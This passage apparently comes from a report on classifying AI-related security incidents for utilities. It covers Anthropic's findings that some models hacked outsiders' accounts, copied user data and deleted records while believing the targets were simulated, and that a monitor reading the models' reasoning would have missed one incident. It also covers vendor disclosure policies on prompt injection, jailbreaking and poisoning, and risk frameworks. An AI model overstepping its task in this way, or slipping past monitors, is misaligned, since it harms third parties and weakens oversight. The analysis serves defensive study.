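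| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted records | Stated that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Concluded that the internet was a replica, and stopped once it recognised the mistake |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it could not abort the task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

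The effects are easy to classify. Copying user data is a loss of confidentiality, and deleting records is a loss of integrity. Under Harry and Gallagher's scheme, the second incident would count as one exploitive event and one disruptive event. Analysts could record the leaked credentials and the malicious package in ATT&CK as they would for a human intruder.

Categories based on intent fit much less well. "Malicious" seems wrong because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempts to hide evidence. "Accident" also seems wrong, because the models carried out attacks over many hours. The fault classes of Avižienis and colleagues include deliberate, non-malicious acts, but were written with people in mind. Howard's nearest objective is "challenge or status", which would group the models with hobbyist hackers.

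The choice among the three DHS categories depends on who files the report. To Anthropic, the incidents look like a failure in design and implementation. A victim would see an intruder with AI tools and might report an attack using AI. If both reports reached the same database, an analyst could count one event twice, under different categories.

A label based on intent can also change even if the facts of the break-in stay the same. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures and that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that they had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs. METR, an independent organisation that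 evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate and could revise the diagnosis again.

The difficulty affects defence as well as record-keeping. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the incident as no risk to real systems. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours.

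Recording what would have stopped the model would be more useful. Anthropic investigated this by restarting the models from points within the incidents and changing the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when it saw added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 mostly continued when its surroundings looked more real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model stopped by itself in the original incident but continued in most of the reruns, so it would be too generous to record it as a model that stops when it recognises a real target.

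Anthropic also recreated parts of the incidents as new tests. In one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took harmful actions only after their output had correctly described the environment as simulated, so it is hard to estimate from the 30% rate how likely they would be to take such actions on real systems.

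Anthropic's search for incidents gives some idea of how many a less well-equipped organisation would miss. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and overlooked a set that contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million it had flagged, and found no other incidents as severe. Few utilities keep records that would allow such a search.

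The known victims included a security company. The case matters to utilities mainly because any intruder can get into an exposed controller. The distributor can't deter a misconfigured test at another company by threatening prosecution, but a locked-down network would stop the test as well as a deliberate intruder.

### What AI vendors accept as a vulnerability

An operator that finds a weakness in a model it has bought depends on the vendor to accept the report. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. About 40% of the 264 paid rewards, 16% had a policy without rewards, and most of the others with a channel offered little more than an email address. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

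Some of these policies list what the vendor will and won't accept. The table gives the number of policies on each side.

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassed authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
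| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented answers) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors most readily accept problems described by the security goal they violate, and 91% of such descriptions were in scope. The old security goals are therefore still useful for getting a vendor's attention, even when the attack is new.

The percentages for particular attacks are based on very few policies. The 80% acceptance rate for adversarial examples represents four policies out of five, so only four of the 264 vendors explicitly invited reports about the kind of weakness the bakery exploits.

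Vendors often excluded a problem because they couldn't fix it directly or because they considered it normal behaviour for a model. OpenAI wrote that model safety problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". This fits the CVE cases, in which whether a flaw could be fixed seemed to matter more than where it was. But extraction is also hard to prevent completely, and nearly every policy that mentions it accepts reports of it. Self-interest probably plays a part, since extraction threatens the vendor's own property.

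These rules could exclude the contractor's hidden line. One policy accepts a report only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. An assistant that omits alarms from a summary changes neither, though the consequences for a control room could be worse than those of an altered account. The distributor might do better to report the problem as "an outsider can suppress alarms on the operators' display" rather than as "prompt injection".

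An infrastructure operator may not know where to send the report. Many applications run on another company's model, which the application's vendor can't retrain. About half of the model providers mentioned AI vulnerabilities or products in their policies, compared with 17% of other vendors. Among sellers of data science and machine-learning platforms, which an electricity distributor might use to build a load forecaster, 68% had no reporting channel.

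Policies don't always show how vendors handle AI vulnerabilities. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, doesn't mention them in its policy but has fixed one that began with a prompt injection. Of the 33 reward programmes with public prices for AI vulnerabilities, 20 paid the same as for ordinary ones, so most of those vendors apparently saw no need for a separate scale. Nine paid more for most severity levels and four paid less.

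Piao and colleagues checked their own labelling more carefully than most of the studies that classify attacks. Two of them independently labelled 100 passages from the policies and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two would have agreed on 20% of passages by chance, a kappa of 0.816 means they agreed on about 85%. But policy writers usually name the problem they are addressing, so a policy is easier to label than an incident in which nobody yet knows what happened.

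They also compared the policies with about 320 incidents from a public database. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, misinformation 15%, and the more technical categories of security attacks and poor capability or robustness 29% together. These shares partly reflect what journalists cover, and journalists are more likely to report a chatbot's offensive answer than a forecast that was 6% too low. The distributor therefore can't use the figures to estimate how often people attack models.

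### How practitioners see attacks on models

Reports also depend on whether staff recognise an attack. In a survey of 12 professionals, published in February 2026, Kakkad and colleagues found that people with education or work experience in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. Concern was not significantly linked to a background in machine learning. If this holds generally, the engineers who build a utility's forecasting model may be less alert to poisoning than the utility's security staff.

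Twelve people are too few to establish a link between background and concern. Ten of them had worked in machine learning, which leaves two for comparison. Kakkad and colleagues also ran six tests of background against concern. If no real links existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.008. The results for security education (p = 0.017) and security work (p = 0.035) are above this threshold. Only a result for privacy background (p = 0.001) is below it, and the paper's text and table seem inconsistent about whether that result concerns education or work.

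The professionals considered confidentiality and integrity more important than availability for the data that goes into models. Among the threats in STRIDE, a common security checklist, they worried most about disclosure and tampering and least about denial of service and elevation of privilege. In operational technology, availability usually ranks above confidentiality, so a model developer and a control-room engineer could agree on the facts about a late forecast but give it different priorities.

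Eight of the 12 respondents had worked with neural networks. When asked which attack best described the danger to them, five chose poisoning, two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse engineering of the model. Five of the 12 said they had come across security vulnerabilities in their own machine-learning projects. That is a high share for attacks that rarely make the news, though people who had seen such problems may have been more willing to answer.

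In a second study, Kakkad and colleagues gave 15 students two capture-the-flag challenges, including one that involved poisoning a bakery's chatbot with misleading messages until it confused one product with another. Only one student had previously learned about attacks on machine learning through such exercises, compared with nine each for web attacks and cryptography. More students rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated after the challenges than before. However, all were volunteers who liked security or such competitions, and Kakkad and colleagues did not test whether they could recognise an attack. A useful follow-up would be to give a utility's engineers a mix of poisoned and merely outdated forecasts and test whether they can tell them apart.

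### Guidance for operational technology

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners support using old and new categories together. They write that AI systems still face ordinary cybersecurity risks, so access control, auditing and encryption still apply, and that AI adds risks of its own, such as prompt injection.

Only one of the ten rows in the risk table covers attacks. Most of the others describe problems that involve no attacker, including poor training data, false alarms that distract operators, staff who forget how to run equipment by hand, and drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change. This balance is sensible for operators, who will probably encounter drift long before a data-poisoning attack.

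However, the table lists lower availability and reduced safety as effects of attacks, drift and false alarms, so these effects don't identify the cause. An engineer who sees the load forecast getting worse may reasonably suspect drift and retrain the model on recent data. If someone has been falsifying those data, retraining will make the forecast even worse. The engineer needs to check where the recent data came from before choosing a remedy.

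Much of the agencies' advice works even if operators haven't correctly diagnosed the problem. The agencies recommend sending data out of the operational network to the AI system, so that the system has no permanent connection back in. They also want operators to be able to turn off AI features and return to conventional automation or manual control. They want staff to learn to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. For the distributor, the one-way flow of data would stop an intruder from using a compromised assistant to reach the breakers. It would not stop planners from believing a false forecast, but checking the forecast against other evidence would help.

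The agencies also advise operators to seek contracts that specify which AI features a product contains, where its models run and whether the vendor may train on the operator's data. They say the vendor should also tell customers if it discovers that its AI can give improper advice. This duty is broader than many of the disclosure policies that Piao and colleagues studied, because it applies whether or not the vendor calls the problem a vulnerability.

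A worked example in the guidance shows how easily an assessment can omit attacks. A fictional company wants a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and cuts downtime by 25%. The company lists only one risk, that wrong predictions could lead it to replace equipment too early. It doesn't list the risk that the model misses a failing generator, which an attacker who altered the sensor readings would probably aim for. The company must, however, protect the collected data and log any changes to them, which would make poisoning harder.

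### Five risk dynamics

A recent alternative to attack labels comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In *SoK* (August 2026), Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues reviewed 226 sources on "frontier AI" (large general-purpose systems such as language models and agents) in critical infrastructure. They argue that labels such as "prompt injection" don't describe how failures spread from one system to another, and propose five "risk dynamics" instead.

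The main example is an AI assistant that a vendor supplies to a transmission grid operator. It reads manuals, incident tickets and vendors' notices, and helps staff diagnose faults. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a switching action that looks correct but is unsafe.

| Risk dynamic | Question | In the grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What does AI newly allow attackers and defenders to do? | The attacker uses AI to tailor the false material |
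| Infiltration pathways | How does the compromise get in? | Through a source that the assistant reads |
| Cross-system propagation | How does the failure spread? | Other tools reuse the wrong information, and neighbouring systems come under strain |
| Control authority | Who or what decides the outcome? | A tired operator accepts the advice because it seems to follow procedure |
| Response capacity | Can the organisation contain the failure and recover? | The vendor and the operator are unsure who is responsible, which delays the diagnosis |

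Analysts using ordinary labels could call parts of this event prompt injection, poisoning, a supply-chain compromise or deception of an operator. Thapa and colleagues accept that those labels are useful but say none of them explains why one false document endangers a region.

When companies share a model, a label for the attack leaves out the important risk that all of them will be compromised at once. Suppose five distributors each have a 1% chance a year that someone compromises their assistant. If they use separate assistants and the compromises are independent, the chance that all five are compromised in the same year is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If they share one assistant, it is 1%. The attack label and the expected number of compromised distributors, 0.05 a year, are the same in both cases, but a compromise of the shared assistant leaves no neighbouring distributor able to help.

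Older classifications account for failures that spread between systems better than Thapa and colleagues suggest. Their paper compares their framework with schemes based on the direction of the attack, the CIA properties, the stage of a model's life and the type of attacker, but not with fault models, which were built to trace a failure from one system into the next. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the assistant's bad advice is a failure of the assistant and an external fault for the control room, and an engineer could continue the chain from there. The more distinctive contribution of Thapa and colleagues' framework is to add the operator's real control and the organisation's readiness to that chain.

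The evidence is thinnest on propagation between systems, which matters most to the argument. Only 23 of the 226 sources bear on it, compared with 157 on new capabilities. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge this gap and attribute it to the difficulty of observing such cascades. They also warn that their counts measure how much has been published, not how often such events occur. Their search terms centred on language models and other general-purpose AI, so the framework may suit the distributor's assistant better than its load forecaster.

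The paper reports no test of whether the framework predicts anything. Its grid example was made up to illustrate all five dynamics, so it can't show that real incidents have the same structure. The methods section describes the sorting of sources as interpretive and gives no measure of agreement between the people who sorted them. Some overlap between categories is deliberate, since a compromised supplier counts as an infiltration pathway when the trouble enters and as propagation when it spreads. If most serious incidents involve all five dynamics, as the example does, the framework will be a good checklist but a poor way to tell incidents apart.

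To compare the two schemes fairly, researchers could give two groups of analysts the opening stages of past incidents, one group with attack labels and the other with the five dynamics, and ask which systems would fail next. A third group with only a map of how the systems connect would show whether either scheme adds anything to ordinary engineering knowledge.

Even without such a test, the review contains a measure that an operator could use now. Thapa and colleagues argue that studies of detectors usually report accuracy or speed, while an operator needs to know the whole time from the start of the trouble to its containment:

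time to containment = detection + checking the alarm + decision + action

Suppose the distributor takes 2 minutes to detect bad advice from its assistant, 8 to check the alarm, 10 to get a manager's approval and 5 to switch to manual procedures, or 25 minutes in all. A detector twice as fast would save 1 minute, while letting the operator on duty turn off the assistant without asking a manager would save 10, whether the bad advice came from an attack or an outdated manual.
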